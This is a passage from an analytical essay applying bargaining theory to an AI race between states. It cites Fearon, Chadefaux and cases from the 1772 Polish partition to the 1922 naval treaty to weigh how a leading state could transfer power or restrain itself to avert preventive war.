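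Small steps also carry a risk. In the example of the shared territory, no single demand was worth a war, but the second state still lost everything. A leader that considers only whether each year's payment is tolerable could lose its advantage in the same way. It would do better to decide at the start how much of that advantage it is willing to lose in total, and to make payments stop automatically at that point. The rival would also need to know the limit, or it might see the end of the payments as a breach.

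### When conversion makes a deal hold

State A could also be the follower in an AI race, strong today but about to be overtaken. The same arithmetic then leads to the opposite conclusion, that B can gain by making its rival stronger. Suppose A expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to 0.1 as B's AI improves. B cannot secure peace by giving A consumer goods or medicines, because even the whole of this year's prize is not enough. But if B gives A something that keeps its later chance at 0.2, such as the means to protect its own forces, A accepts peace. B ends up with 0.9 instead of the 0.7 it could expect from a war.

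A share that A could never convert into power would fail here. The table also shows that, above the minimum of 0.2, B can let A have more power instead of more wealth. B can keep 40 percent of this year's prize if A's chance of winning stays at 0.6, but nothing if that chance falls to 0.2. A leader that refuses to share any power may therefore have to give up much more wealth.

Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state might give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Chadefaux developed the idea into a proof that shifts in power don't lead to war if two states know their odds of winning and can bargain over the sources of power as well as over what they are disputing. This holds however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

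States have made bargains of this kind. Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria's leaders, who thought the balance of power was at risk. Russia did not give up its advance, but Austria received Polish territory in the partition of 1772. This restored the balance at the expense of Poland, which had no say. A leading state and its rival could similarly agree today on a balance that left both much stronger than their neighbours.

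The European Coal and Steel Community, created by treaty in 1951, is a more encouraging case. It put French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. Germany could grow richer, but it could not easily turn those industries to war without France noticing. Chadefaux contrasts this with the Treaty of Versailles, which had held back Germany's economy. The authority had no army to enforce its rules, so it depended on early warning. The community also had commercial aims, so its effect on security is hard to isolate.

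The proof is weaker for AI income than for warships because it assumes that the things that give a state power are separate from the things it enjoys, and money is both. A rising state that pays with money has to give up some consumption now to reassure its rival about the future. If it cares much less about the future than its rival does, it may not pay enough. Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pairing could be a rising democracy, whose leaders are impatient, and a declining autocracy. The United States and China would fit that description if the United States pulled away in AI. But he also says that nobody can directly observe how patient a government is, so this is more a conjecture than a finding.

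Both sides also have to know roughly how much strength a share adds. In the example, B has to keep A's later chance at 0.2 or more. If B thinks a shipment of chips will do that but A thinks the shipment will leave A's chance at 0.1, A attacks even though B believes its offer is sufficient. Military planners have little experience of wars fought with advanced AI, so a disagreement of that size would not be surprising.

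### Payments that the leader could cancel

A serious objection to any deal that pays a rival over a long period is that once the leader gains a decisive advantage, it can cancel every later payment without consequences. Suppose the leader promises thirty annual payments but expects to gain a decisive advantage after three. The rival can rely only on the first three payments, so doubling or tripling the other 27 would not make the offer any better.

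The leader might still choose to pay. Five percent of an enormous income might be easy to spare, and the leader might want a reputation for keeping its word or think that paying is right. But the rival has to rely for its security on the goodwill of a future government it will have no way to influence.

The rival would therefore have good reason to ask for assets it could hold and defend. In Fearon's 1996 model, a very weak state can sometimes keep a small territory because it is not worth a war to conquer. A yearly payment has no such protection, since the leader saves money by cancelling it. A data center on the rival's own soil is safer because the leader would have to attack it or disable it remotely, and the rival can partly guard against both.

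The help also has to be large enough to matter. In the two-period example, a 0.1 chance of winning a later war is worth nothing to A, because the damage A would suffer from fighting equals its expected gain. Raising A's chance from zero to 0.1 would make the leader less secure without getting A a better peace. A leader that hands over only a token amount of military technology might therefore end up less safe and still not have a deal.

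Timing matters just as much. The rival needs these assets before the leader pulls ahead, but the leader will not want to hand them over until the rival has stopped its programme. They could move in stages, with the rival closing one part of its programme each time the leader delivers something, so that neither ever gives up much more than the other. This works like the instalments described earlier, and it fails in the same way if any stage involves a jump.

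The leader would also want the assets to protect the rival without helping it attack anyone. Quieter missile submarines and better-protected command networks nearly meet this condition, because they make retaliation more certain but are of little use for invading a neighbour. Cyber defence is harder to classify, since a model that finds flaws in the rival's own software can also find flaws in other people's software.

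The leader could instead reassure its rival by holding itself back. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 worked partly this way. The United States was on course to overtake the British navy but agreed to destroy 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. Britain could trust this restraint for some time because a new battleship took years to build. A leader that paused its AI training might be able to restart in weeks, so its rival would have much less reason to rely on the pause unless the leader also gave up something it could not quickly replace.
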